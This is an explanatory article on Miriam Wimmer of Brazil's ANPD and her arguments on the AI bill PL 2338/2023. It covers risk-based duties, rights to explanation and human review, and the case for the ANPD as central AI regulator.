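# Miriam Wimmer on Brazil's AI bill and the data protection authority as AI regulator

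## Miriam Wimmer, the ANPD and the making of the AI bill

Miriam Wimmer is a Brazilian specialist in telecommunications and data protection law. She has been a director of the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, since November 2020, and in 2022 she sat on the commission of jurists whose draft became the country's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023. In her public work on AI, she mainly argues that the law should scale the duties on an AI system to the harm it could do and give enforceable rights to the people it affects, and that Brazil needs one central authority to keep AI rules consistent across the economy. She has proposed the ANPD for that role.

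At a Senate hearing on regulatory models on 24 October 2023, Wimmer said there was "a great functional convergence" (author's translation) between Brazil's data protection law and the AI proposals before Congress, according to the transcript in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). She then argued for a central regulator that would work alongside the bodies supervising single industries. She said her points conveyed the ANPD's view and drew on a technical note by its technology and research staff. Congresso em Foco reported that on another occasion, while a Senate committee was still debating the bill, she told journalists that a specific AI law could be an important step and that the ANPD could supervise it. In statements like these, it is hard to separate a director's own opinion from the authority's official position.

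Her career helps explain the second claim in particular. Wimmer has a master's degree in public law and a doctorate in communication, and has been a civil servant at Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, since 2006. *Senado aprova nomes para primeira diretoria da ANPD*, a notice from Serpro, the federal data-processing company, also mentions her service on Brazil's internet steering committee. She worked at the ministry of science, technology, innovation and communications under Marcos Pontes, who later became a senator and chaired the 2023 hearing. She was running the government's department of telecommunications services when the president chose her for the ANPD, according to Licks Legal's *President Bolsonaro appoints five Directors to govern the new ANPD*. She has also taught and published on digital regulation.

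Wimmer had worked both in a ministry that made policy and in an agency that applied it. At the hearing she suggested that division as a model for AI, citing Anatel as an example. The government would set policy for education, science or communications, and a body with technical independence would interpret and enforce the law.

### The data protection law and its authority

The LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, governs the handling of personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It applies to companies in every industry and to nearly all of the public sector. Organisations must assess the risks of handling personal data, adopt safeguards, and report security incidents that could harm people. The law also provides for a written impact report for riskier operations.

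Article 20 is the part of the LGPD most relevant to AI. It covers decisions that affect a person's interests and are made solely by automated processing of personal data, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The person can ask for a review of the decision and for information about the criteria and procedures behind it. The company may withhold that information to protect trade secrets, but the ANPD can then audit the system for discrimination. The article does not forbid fully automated decisions, and the LGPD does not apply to AI systems that process no personal data. Wimmer acknowledged part of this gap when she told the senators that AI can cause security incidents that have nothing to do with individuals.

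The ANPD has final authority within the public administration to interpret the LGPD. It also writes regulations, after public consultation, and investigates and punishes breaches. It can issue a warning, order an organisation to block or delete data, or suspend a processing operation. It can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per infringement, but it cannot fine public bodies. It can also act before a case ends, as it did in July 2024 when it suspended Meta's use of personal data to train AI. Its largest penalty is the R$153.7 million fine on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for its handling of children's and teenagers' data. The ANPD (2026) announced in August that ByteDance had also committed to a compliance plan.

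Fines of that size are rare. The authority prefers to advise and correct before it punishes, which Brazilian regulators call responsive enforcement. In one exercise it checked whether 56 companies and public bodies had appointed a data protection officer and opened a channel for complaints. Twenty-seven complied in full and eight received warnings. The remaining 21 did not answer, and the ANPD opened proceedings against them. Those 21 cases make up more than half of the 36 sanctioning cases it had opened in six years, and by October 2026 it had finished only eight of the 36. Queiroz (2026), in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD*, took these figures from the authority's anniversary report and read them as a sign that enforcement has lagged behind growth. The staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 412 in October 2026, mostly through loans from other bodies and temporary contracts. Case counts are a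 crude measure for a regulator that tries to settle matters early, as Queiroz concedes, but any proposal to give the ANPD a second large field of work should take them into account.

A board of five directors heads the authority. Brazil's president nominates the directors, and the Senate approves or rejects each nominee. One director acts as rapporteur on a case and presents a reasoned vote to the others, and the majority decides. A board decision is therefore not Wimmer's alone, even if she voted for it.

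The ANPD came into being on 6 November 2020, when its first board was named, according to one of its representatives' remarks to senators in the Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023) of 17 October 2023. Board members received staggered terms of two to six years. Three of the five had an army background, including the president, Waldemar Gonçalves Ortunho Júnior, a reserve colonel. Critics objected to soldiers on the board of a body that protects fundamental rights. Wimmer came from the civil service and received the shortest term, two years, as the Senado Federal's *Mensagem (SF) n° 74, de 2020* (2020) shows. The Senate approved a second term in November 2022. According to the Senado Federal's record, the official gazette published her reappointment for four years on 16 December 2022, so her term runs to mid-December 2026.

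### The commission of jurists

By early 2022 Congress was considering three AI bills: 5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed 21/2020. All three aimed to set principles and guidelines for developing and using AI. The president of the Senate set up the commission of jurists (CJSUBIA, from its Portuguese initials) to draft a single text that could replace them.

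The commission had eighteen members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Several other members, including Wimmer, Bruno Bioni and Ana Frazão, were also known for work on data protection or the regulation of digital markets, so the draft's resemblance to the LGPD is not surprising.

The commission's public hearings brought together more than 50 experts from government, business, civil society and universities. In a position paper, the ANPD describes the hearings and says it is proud that Wimmer was a member of the commission. The final report, which was more than 900 pages long, contained the draft bill.

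The best record of Wimmer's part in making the bill is the Senado Federal's *Ata da 8ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes and transcript of a meeting on 10 June 2022. She opened the meeting, which was one day of an international seminar, and co-moderated a panel with Mendes on data protection and AI. The panel's speakers came from the Future of Privacy Forum (a US think tank), the Polytechnic University of Turin, the Africa Digital Rights' Hub and the US Federal Trade Commission. Later panels that day covered risk-based regulation, industry views and liability.

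Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, of the Future of Privacy Forum, gave the commission a reason to look beyond data protection law. She first showed what such law can already do, citing more than 70 cases in which European courts and authorities applied the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, to facial recognition in schools, automated credit scoring and the screening of job applicants. She also compared article 20 of the LGPD with article 22 of the GDPR. Regulators have read the European article as a ban on fully automated decisions with serious effects, subject to exceptions, while the Brazilian article gives people only a right to ask for review afterwards.

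She then described a Hungarian case in which a company had used AI to detect emotions in recordings of customers' calls, so that it could call the angriest back first. The Hungarian authority found several breaches of the GDPR and fined the company €650,000, but the developer of the emotion-recognition system faced no consequences. Zanfir-Fortuna suggested that this might be a limit of existing data protection law. An AI law can impose duties on both the developer of a system and the company that uses it.

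Alessandro Mantelero, of the Polytechnic University of Turin, distinguished two ways of regulating AI by risk. The first weighs a system's benefits against its harms on a single scale, so that smoother city traffic might offset a loss of freedom of movement. The second, which he thought more familiar from data protection, puts fundamental rights first and does not let economic gain alone override them. He favoured the second, together with an assessment before the system goes into use. The distinction matters for Wimmer's first claim because "risk-based" could describe either method.

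It is unclear how far any of this persuaded Wimmer. After Zanfir-Fortuna's talk, she singled out the European principle that data processing should serve humanity and called the comparison with the LGPD very interesting. But she was thanking a speaker as moderator, so her remarks are weak evidence of her own position. The draft was the collective work of eighteen people, and her membership of the group shows that she helped to make it, but not that she wrote any particular clause.

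### The bill in Congress

On 3 May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023. It sorted AI systems by risk and gave rights to the people they affect. The Senate sent the bill and its rivals to a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, which had 13 full members and 13 substitutes, according to a later Senate transcript. Under the ordinary procedure, the bills would have gone separately through several committees, which could have taken years and produced conflicting texts. The CTIA initially had 120 days but needed more than a year, during which it rewrote the jurists' text and added many points from bill 21/2020. The version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024 made the ANPD coordinator of a national system of AI regulators, the SIA.

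The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, which created a special committee for it in 2025, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Outside groups sent in proposals, including *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) from the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil.

In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate before going further (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A bill that began in the Senate goes back there if the Chamber amends it, so the deputies might achieve little by passing a text the senators didn't support. By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until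 after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

In early December 2026, after the elections, the bill was still pending in the Chamber. There had been no news since October of a vote there or of a new report from Ribeiro. Brazil therefore still has no general AI law, and the LGPD remains the main statute through which the ANPD can act on AI.

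Delay may also change which senators decide on the bill. President Lula won re-election, but the Senate that takes office in 2027 will have a right-wing majority, according to VEJA's *Reeleito, Lula poderá indicar nomes para todas as cadeiras de agências reguladoras* (2026). If the Chamber amends the bill and finishes next year, that Senate, rather than the one that approved the bill in 2024, will take the final vote on the changes.

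### Wimmer's position in late 2026

The same change in the Senate could also affect the ANPD's board. Ortunho's six-year term as president ended on 6 November 2026. By 12 November, Iagê Zendron Miola was signing orders as interim president, as Queiroz (2026) reported in *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria para estudos*. Miola had joined the board in December 2024 for a four-year term, according to the Senado Federal. He was still interim president on 1 December, when the official gazette published another of his orders, as Queiroz (2026) reported in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*.

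Wimmer was still a director in early December, with her term due to end on the 15th. In July, Santiago (2026) had written in *Deadlock over key appointments unlikely to constrain Brazil's privacy watchdog* that the ANPD would probably lose both her and Ortunho, with no guarantee of permanent replacements by the end of the year. Santiago did not expect this to hamper the authority much, because it had grown stronger and temporary appointees could fill the seats.

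The ANPD became a federal regulatory agency when its status changed, and the general rules for these agencies allow temporary directors. The agency proposes three of its own senior staff for each vacancy, and the president of the republic picks one, who can serve for up to 180 days. Petronotícias' *Júlio Nishida assumirá temporariamente vaga de diretor da ANP* (2026) describes the procedure at the oil and gas regulator, where the government used it in October. It is not yet clear whether the government will do the same at the ANPD.

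The government would rather submit permanent nominees to the current Senate than to the next one. As of 24 November, its allies were still due to meet to agree on nominations for the regulatory agencies (Sabóia, 2026, *A reunião da base do governo que deve alinhar indicações para agências*). By early December, the government had not announced a successor to Wimmer.

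## Her case for AI rules based on risk and rights

The jurists' draft rests on the ideas that the makers and users of an AI system must do more to control it the more harm it could do, and that the people it affects have rights against its decisions whatever its level of risk. Wimmer had explored much of this in an academic article before the commission existed. In 2023 she told senators that the LGPD already worked in a similar way.

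### The bill as filed in 2023

Pacheco's *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (2023) requires suppliers to make a preliminary assessment of each AI system's level of risk before they sell the system or put it into service. A supplier that decides its system is not high-risk must keep a record of the assessment. The regulator can overrule the result, order a fuller study and penalise a supplier whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

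The bill bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, to push people into harming their own health or safety. It also bars public authorities from scoring people in general on their behaviour or personality and using the scores, illegitimately or disproportionately, to decide on access to goods, services and public policies. Police may use live facial recognition and similar tools in public places only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it. Even then, they may use these tools only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to find victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress.

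The high-risk list has fourteen entries. It includes systems that control traffic or the water supply, decide who gets into a school, sift job applicants, score people for credit, judge claims for social benefits, dispatch ambulances or assist medical diagnosis. The regulator can add new uses after consulting the public and any regulator of the industry concerned. The criteria for adding a use include how many people the system affects, whether they could recover from the harm, and how hard the system is to audit.

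A high-risk system needs an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how it may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. Functionally independent specialists carry it out. They record the foreseeable risks and benefits, the likelihood and severity of harm, the results of tests (especially for discrimination) and the risk that remains after safeguards. If the harm could be irreversible, they must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. The company updates the study throughout the system's life, shares it with the regulator and publishes its conclusions, except for trade secrets.

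A separate chapter gives rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk tier. People can find out beforehand that they are dealing with AI and what it does. They can ask for an explanation, which the company must provide free within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. They can contest a result and request human review if it has legal effects or significantly affects their interests. If human review is provably impossible, the company must re-examine the decision by another effective means. A human must make the final decision when the effects would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety. The bill also forbids discrimination, including through criteria that look neutral but disadvantage a vulnerable group.

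The Senate's text of December 2024 kept the risk-based approach, according to the legal briefing *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024). But the Senate made the preliminary assessment optional, with wording that a company "may" carry one out. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, has proposed different wording for the article on this assessment. The Senate also split the chapter on rights. Everyone affected by an AI system would still have the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, but only people affected by high-risk systems would have the rights to explanation, contestation and human review.

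### Six likenesses to the LGPD

Wimmer presented the ANPD's view of the 2023 version of the bill to the CTIA. She named six similarities between the bill and the LGPD, according to the transcript, the Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

She began with rights. Both the bill and the LGPD provide for explanation, review of automated decisions, transparency and access to information. The bill's rights also cover a system's recommendations and predictions, whereas article 20 of the LGPD applies only to decisions made without human involvement.

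Wimmer also said the bill and the LGPD take very similar approaches to risk, because the LGPD makes organisations base their data governance on an assessment of risks and impacts. The methods are similar, but the LGPD mostly leaves organisations to judge the risk of their own activities. The bill specifies which uses are high-risk and also lists banned AI systems, for which the LGPD has no equivalent.

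Data protection and algorithmic impact assessments are more alike. A company that has written a data protection impact report would find much of the algorithmic version familiar, though it covers a wider subject. At the 2022 panel that Wimmer co-moderated, Mantelero told the commission that assessing effects on human rights differs from assessing data protection because each right needs its own analysis. He argued that a single system might affect free expression and physical safety in quite different ways, and that one overall number would hide the difference, according to the Senado Federal.

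Wimmer also likened AI incident notices to data breach notices, but she noted that AI incidents need not involve personal data or even individuals. Under the bill, companies would have to report serious threats to life, the failure of critical infrastructure, grave damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. If a faulty AI system cut off a city's water, the operator would have to report it even if no personal data had leaked. A regulator used to data breaches would know how to run a reporting system, but it would need other expertise to investigate the cause.

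Her last two points were coordination between public bodies, which led into the second half of her speech, and public consultation before new rules. She noted that the ANPD had won a federal gold seal for good regulatory practice two years in a row. Consultation does little to tie the bill to data protection in particular, though, because the bill takes the consultation procedure from the general law on regulatory agencies. Wimmer could also have mentioned fines, which have the same ceiling in the 2023 bill as in the LGPD. Most of the similarities concern how a regulator works, so they are better evidence that a data protection authority could apply an AI law than that the law has the right content.

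### Must a human do the review?

Article 20 gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but it does not specify who must review it. Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *“Falhas de IA” e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, trace the omission to a dispute between the government and Congress. The original LGPD required review by a natural person. In 2018 the government removed those words through a provisional measure, an executive act that takes effect at once but needs approval from Congress. Congress restored human review and left the details to the ANPD, which would have had to consider the size of the organisation and the volume of data it handled. The president vetoed the addition.

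The veto message argued that requiring human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups. It also predicted that consumers would get less credit, which would affect inflation and monetary policy. Wimmer and Doneda also criticized the vetoed clause. They objected that its criteria were about business and economics, while the purpose of a right to review is to protect a person's autonomy.

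The surviving text could allow a company to answer a complaint about one automated decision with another automated decision. Wimmer and Doneda describe the controversy without offering a definitive interpretation. In an article he co-wrote, Juliano Maranhão of the University of São Paulo treats the Brazilian right to review as one of the features that set the LGPD apart from European law.

The ANPD could clarify the point by regulation, and legislators have taken it up again outside the main AI bill. In June 2026, a congressional committee on science, technology and innovation approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers. The bill includes human review of automated decisions and audits to guard against algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

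### When a decision needs a human

Wimmer's co-author, Danilo Doneda, was a law professor who had coordinated the drafting of the preliminary bill behind the LGPD. Their article appeared in the journal *Direito Público* when she was already an ANPD director, but it is better evidence of her thinking than a speech on the authority's behalf because it is academic work under her own name.

Wimmer and Doneda open with a Scottish football club whose AI cameras kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball. Besides such errors of perception, there are errors that come from bad programming or from historical data that reproduce discrimination, and developers may be able to reduce these. But Wimmer and Doneda argue that a system can also fail when its error rate is acceptable, if the decision depends on values or perceptions that a machine cannot have. Their example is autonomous weapons, on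 which Wimmer had written separately. Even a weapon that performed well under the laws of war could not feel compassion or recognise human dignity, so people may reasonably object to letting it decide whom to kill. They see similar problems in prison sentencing, the allocation of hospital beds and some social media moderation.

A human may be needed to catch mistakes or to make a decision legitimate. Existing law does little to clarify when this is so. The European rule depends on whether a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the Brazilian one on whether it affects a person's "interests", which could include trivial ones. Human review may also achieve little, because the reviewer may not understand the system or may have far too many cases to examine. People also tend to believe that machines are more accurate, which makes it hard to justify overruling them.

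Wimmer and Doneda propose that the need for a human grows with the possible damage to fundamental rights, the risk of discrimination and the difficulty of undoing the effects. It is also greater when right and wrong are matters of subjective judgement. These factors also affect timing. A right to review is of little use once an irreversible decision has taken effect, so a human may have to take part beforehand. They suggest using impact assessments to work this out and draw on earlier work by Mantelero, whose *Electronic Democracy and Digital Justice* (2021) appeared in the same issue of the journal.

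Human review is also less necessary when people can understand and audit the system, when its possible effect on rights is small, or when the person affected can adjust its settings. Wimmer and Doneda describe a risk matrix in which organisations should avoid automated decisions altogether in some high-risk cases, while transparency may be enough in low-risk ones. They conclude that human review "is not an indispensable element in all cases" (author's translation).

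If some decisions ethically require a human, no amount of transparency can replace one. Yet the article's conclusion treats human review as a means to decisions that are legitimate, reliable, fair and understandable, and other safeguards can serve the same purpose. Both claims can be true of different decisions, but the article gives no firm test for telling those decisions apart, because its authors think too much depends on context. A law has to distinguish them, and a list of high-risk uses is one way to do it.

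Wimmer and Doneda also argue that rights alone are not enough, because reviews and explanations place a heavy burden on the person who has to ask for them and may come after the damage. They therefore call for broader governance and supervision, adjusted to the risks. The 2023 bill likewise gives companies duties that apply before anyone complains. Its rule on irreversible decisions is also close to Wimmer and Doneda's reasoning, but this does not show that Wimmer wrote it, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which their article cites, contains much the same rule.

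### A rejected job applicant

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to score job applications and automatically rejects everyone below a set score. Under the LGPD, a rejected applicant can ask for a review of the decision and for the criteria and procedures behind it. If the employer withholds the criteria and procedures as trade secrets, the ANPD can audit the tool for discrimination. But the applicant has no clear right to have a person do the review.

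The applicant's position is weaker if a recruiter glances at the scores before sending the rejections. The employer can then argue that the decision was not solely automated and that article 20 does not apply. Wimmer and Doneda explain that European data protection authorities closed this gap in their guidance on the GDPR, which counts human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. The wording of article 20 leaves open how much human involvement is enough.

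Pacheco's 2023 bill classifies recruitment as high-risk. The applicant would learn in advance that the employer used AI, what the tool did and what role humans played. After the rejection, she could ask how much the tool contributed, which data it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted the criteria in her case. She would have these rights even though a recruiter glanced at the result, because they also cover recommendations. She could challenge a conclusion drawn from unsuitable data or unreliable statistics, and ask for a human to review it.

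The supplier and the employer would also have to test the tool, take measures against bias and publish the conclusions of the impact assessment, whatever she did. If the tool caused her a loss, they would be liable without proof of fault, each according to its part in the damage. She would still have no right to the job, and would have to request an explanation herself.

### Rights as limits, and the European comparison

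A risk-based law must still specify what happens when a system is both useful and harmful. Mantelero distinguished between weighing a system's benefits against rights and treating rights as limits that economic gain cannot override. The 2023 bill mostly takes the second approach. It bans certain subliminal systems regardless of their benefits, and it requires a public body to stop using a high-risk system if the body cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks.

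But the bill still leaves some room for weighing. Its impact assessment records benefits alongside risks, with no rule for comparing them. Its ban on social scoring covers only illegitimate or disproportionate scores, so a public body could argue that its own was proportionate. Wimmer and Doneda's matrix treats rights as limits for the gravest decisions but also allows trade-offs between safeguards for less serious ones.

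Mantelero had doubts about fixed lists of risky uses, which the European Union was then proposing. He told the commission that industries would argue over who belonged on the list and that companies would try to define their products out of its categories. Many small effects could also add up to a large one. The jurists' draft addresses some of these problems by letting the regulator add to the list and reclassify individual systems.

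At the end of the panel, Wimmer repeated in English a question that Mendes had asked in Portuguese about whether AI was compatible with established data protection principles, such as using data only for a stated purpose and collecting as little as possible. Zanfir-Fortuna thought it was, provided that further safeguards, such as algorithmic impact assessments, supplemented the principles. Mantelero was very sceptical and said that data protection alone was not enough. Teki Akuetteh, formerly head of Ghana's data protection commission, thought the principles suited AI that uses personal data but not every kind of AI. She also advised Brazil to consider its role in researching, developing or deploying AI before choosing a framework. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Wimmer, as moderator, did not answer the question herself.

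She has also spoken abroad, at the Global Privacy Summit in 2022 and 2023, both times in a session on Latin American authorities, according to *Miriam Wimmer*, her profile at the IAPP, the international association of privacy professionals that holds the summit. Her view of the European model is clearer from the article with Doneda, in which they found the GDPR's rule on automated decisions more detailed than Brazil's, but still too vague to determine when a particular decision needs a human.

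### Objections from industry and civil society

P&D Brasil, an association of Brazilian technology manufacturers, told the commission of jurists in April 2022 that excessive duties on low-risk uses could make AI unviable in some industrial processes and harm the economy. Its legal adviser, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, supported regulation by risk but wanted the law to take into account each system's specific purpose. He said a driverless seeding machine on a farm is much less dangerous than a driverless car in a street, according to the Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

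The jurists' draft addressed that point by classifying autonomous vehicles as high-risk only if their use could physically endanger people. It also let the regulator set different conditions for small companies and startups. Other high-risk categories were very broad. For example, "applications in the area of health" (author's translation) could cover a hospital's appointment software as well as a diagnostic tool. Every system, even a harmless one, needed a preliminary assessment.

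The Senate removed that last burden by making the assessment optional, but this strengthens an objection from civil society. If a company never assesses its system, it may never find out that the system is high-risk, and people may not know which rights they have. Before the Senate voted, campaigners had complained about how the bill was being rewritten. In comments on the CTIA's preliminary text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and other groups called its provisions on autonomous weapons surprisingly permissive and noted that it partly restored the original high-risk list. A researcher told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only partly sufficient, because many uses had left the high-risk list and many rules had become good practices.

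Data Privacy Brasil, also a civil society organisation, was less critical. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, it welcomed the text that the CTIA had approved unanimously on 5 December 2024 and judged that the text still protected fundamental rights. It also makes sense to grade duties by use. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explains that facial recognition may be low-risk when used to unlock a phone and high-risk when used to monitor a crowd.

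That reason justifies different duties for companies, but it is a weaker argument for removing the right to an explanation. Wimmer and Doneda would allow less human involvement in low-risk decisions partly because transparency can make up for it. The Senate's text removes both the right to human review and the right to an explanation for systems below the high-risk tier. People affected by those systems would have to rely on article 20 of the LGPD, which applies only if the decision was fully automated and used their personal data.

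## Her case for the ANPD as central AI regulator

The 2023 bill created rights and duties but left the executive to designate a "competent authority" within the federal administration to enforce them. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) records that the commission of jurists held a panel on the choice of regulator in May 2022, with speakers from universities, business groups and digital rights organisations. Wimmer took up the question in the second half of her speech of 24 October 2023 and called it perhaps one of the most contentious in the debate.

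### The argument for a centre

Wimmer began with the fragmentation of Brazilian government. Ministries, regulatory agencies and federal, state and municipal bodies all have their own powers, and AI, like personal data, is used in all their fields. If each regulator interpreted a general law such as the LGPD or the AI bill for itself, companies and individuals could face overlapping demands and conflicting interpretations, leaving them unsure of their rights and obligations.

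She concluded that a general law needs a central authority to keep its interpretation consistent. Such a body could also respond faster to new problems and give developers, companies and public bodies a single source of guidance. Industry regulators could still write their own AI rules, as long as these followed the central authority's interpretation of the general law.

Wimmer based her case on the ANPD's experience. For almost three years it had applied one law, the LGPD, to very different industries, and it dealt daily with Anatel, the Central Bank, the securities commission and the health and education sectors. The LGPD left those bodies' powers in place while giving the ANPD final authority to interpret the law. Wimmer thought a very similar arrangement could work for AI.

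She did not describe any conflict between regulators that this arrangement had resolved. Allevato (2024), in *ANPD's Compiled Technical Notes In 2023*, gives an example of the ANPD interpreting the LGPD in regulated markets. In a note on finance and telecommunications, the authority took a narrow view of the rule that lets companies use personal data to protect credit, holding that it covers only processing that helps assess whether a person can meet their financial commitments. The example does not show what happens when the Central Bank disagrees with an ANPD interpretation.

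Wimmer also said it was a mistake to contrast centralised with decentralised regulation, because a new regulator could not replace the expertise of the bodies that know their industries best. She was right that the two can coexist, and nobody at the hearing proposed abolishing the sectoral regulators. But someone still has to prevail when regulators disagree, and that is much of what people mean by centralisation. A few weeks later, the ANPD's *Sandbox Regulatório* (2023), a set of slides for a public consultation, described the agency's position at the Senate as support for "a more centralised regulatory approach" (author's translation).

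She argued that the ANPD could take on more responsibilities only if the state strengthened it and gave it the technical independence and the administrative and decision-making autonomy that regulatory agencies and Cade, the competition authority, already had.

### The four parts of Technical Note 16/2023

The ANPD had set out the design in Technical Note 16/2023, dated a week before the hearing. In the note, according to Allevato, the ANPD argues that it is the ideal central authority and divides the work among four bodies.

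The executive would make policy, while the ANPD would interpret and enforce the law. Wimmer told the senators that the executive would also keep charge of the national AI strategy. Sectoral regulators would coordinate with the ANPD, and Wimmer suggested a permanent forum, modelled on one in the LGPD, where they could look for common positions. An advisory council would give the public a part in decisions. She considered the council vital because AI affects so many groups, but she did not say who should sit on it.

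The forum and the council could both influence the central regulator, but Wimmer did not propose giving either a veto. If the forum failed to agree, the body with final authority to interpret the law would presumably decide.

### The powers the ANPD asked for in 2024

In April 2024 Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, presented a new text of the bill. It created the SIA, a system in which regulators such as Anatel and the Central Bank would work under a coordinating authority. The executive would still choose that authority. In May the ANPD responded with amendments in its *PL 2338* (2024) and described itself as the most suitable body to lead the system. A team of ANPD staff drafted the amendments, so they are evidence of the institution's position but only indirect evidence of Wimmer's.

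Gomes's text gave the coordinator full power to make rules and impose penalties over activities that had no regulator of their own. The ANPD wanted to delete this clause because it thought the line between "full" and partial powers would be hard to draw in practice. Under the ANPD's version, the coordinator could also make AI rules for supervised industries, after consulting their regulators.

The coordinator would issue the general rules and work with the other regulators to specify which uses were high-risk. It alone could impose the AI law's penalties. Its powers over AI systems would take precedence over the related powers of other public bodies. It would also have the final say within the administration on what the law meant and on the extent of its own powers, including in its own disputes over jurisdiction.

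Sectoral regulators would keep the power to write AI rules for their industries. The coordinator would have to comment on their drafts, but they could reject its comments. They could also run their own regulatory sandboxes within general limits, and they would still apply the penalties in their own laws. The coordinator would have to hear them before suspending a company's AI system or barring the company from using a database, but not before imposing a fine. They would lose the power Gomes had offered them to make exceptions to the high-risk list for their own markets.

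The ANPD also tried to write Wimmer's condition into the bill. Its amendments required the coordinator to be free of hierarchical control and have directors with fixed terms. It pointed out that the coordinator would have to regulate the government itself.

Many of these clauses copy the LGPD, including the one that makes the ANPD's powers prevail. The amendments are therefore consistent with Wimmer's speech, in which she presented the LGPD as the model. But the same wording could apply much more broadly in an AI law, because handling personal data is one part of what a bank or telephone company does, whereas an AI system may carry out its core business. Abraão Balbino e Silva, Anatel's executive superintendent, told the 2023 hearing that the next generation of mobile networks would be one large AI application. If so, a clause giving the ANPD priority on "AI systems" could give it priority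 over Anatel on how the network runs.

In December 2024 the Senate named the ANPD as coordinator but kept a limit that the ANPD had wanted to remove, under which it would have full powers only where no sectoral regulator existed. The following year Data Privacy Brasil (2025) commissioned a legal opinion on how to divide powers between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities under this "decentralised-hybrid" model (author's translation) and how to prevent overlaps. This suggests that the Senate's text had not settled either point.

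### A bank's credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses an AI model that gives lower credit scores to loan applicants from certain postcodes. Gomes's text included credit scoring in its high-risk list, except for systems that detect fraud. The ANPD wanted to replace the list in the law with general criteria and regulations. Under its amendments, the bank would assess the model against those criteria, and the ANPD could settle whether it was high-risk by putting credit scoring on its own list.

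The Central Bank would decide whether the model predicted defaults well enough for the bank to lend safely, and how banks should test such models. The ANPD would decide what the algorithmic impact assessment had to contain and whether the bank had broken the AI law.

The Central Bank might regard the postcode as a legitimate predictor of default, while the ANPD might consider it indirect discrimination against poor or Black applicants. Under the amendments, the ANPD's reading of the AI law would prevail. It could fine the bank without consulting the Central Bank. It could also suspend the model over the Central Bank's objections, after hearing them. The bank's remaining option would be to go to court.

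The bank would at least know whose interpretation counted, which is the certainty Wimmer wanted. But a data protection authority could switch off a lending model against the advice of the Central Bank, which is responsible for the stability of the banking system. A duty to hear the Central Bank offers limited protection against a bad decision.

### Rival models at the hearing

Senator Pontes had suggested a different central body when he opened the hearing. Each agency would deal with AI in its own field and send information to this body, perhaps a council, which would make decisions on protection and development. He presented this as one idea among several and did not say who would belong to the council. Wimmer's plan also connected the agencies, but it gave the decisions to a regulator with technical independence and made the council advisory.

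Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's mint, opposed any central AI authority, even one that only coordinated. He argued that risks come from activities, not from a particular technology. A driverless car can crash because of a faulty sensor or a conventional controller. An employer can discriminate with a simple programmed rule that rejects women of childbearing age. An AI law could miss both problems, while a regulator responsible for road safety or employment could deal with the whole risk. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Ferreira also thought coordination was political work that belonged to Congress and the executive, which have democratic legitimacy.

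Wimmer's division of labour partly addresses that last point because it leaves policy to the executive. But deciding whether a bank may use postcodes is hard to classify as either policy or technical interpretation. Ferreira also predicted that a coordinator would add to the overlap, since one AI product can pass through several companies under different regulators. Wimmer did not answer this in the debate.

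Balbino thought the senators were choosing a regulator too early, before anyone knew which systems would need certification, and he did not propose Anatel or any other body for the job. He wanted a law of principles and transparency rules that let existing bodies act. He also said that a regulator needs autonomy, skilled staff and time, and that a new rule may go unapplied for five or ten years while the body responsible for it matures. Anatel had an interest in a model that relied on established agencies, but his point about time applies to any new regulator.

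Loren Spíndola, who led the AI working group of the software industry association Abes, doubted that one law could cover every kind of AI. She preferred regulating particular uses when the need arose. The government could, for instance, bring together the companies and regulators already involved with driverless cars. She pointed out that consumer, civil, criminal and data protection law already gave injured people a remedy, and said that ChatGPT would not have been available if the bill had been in force.

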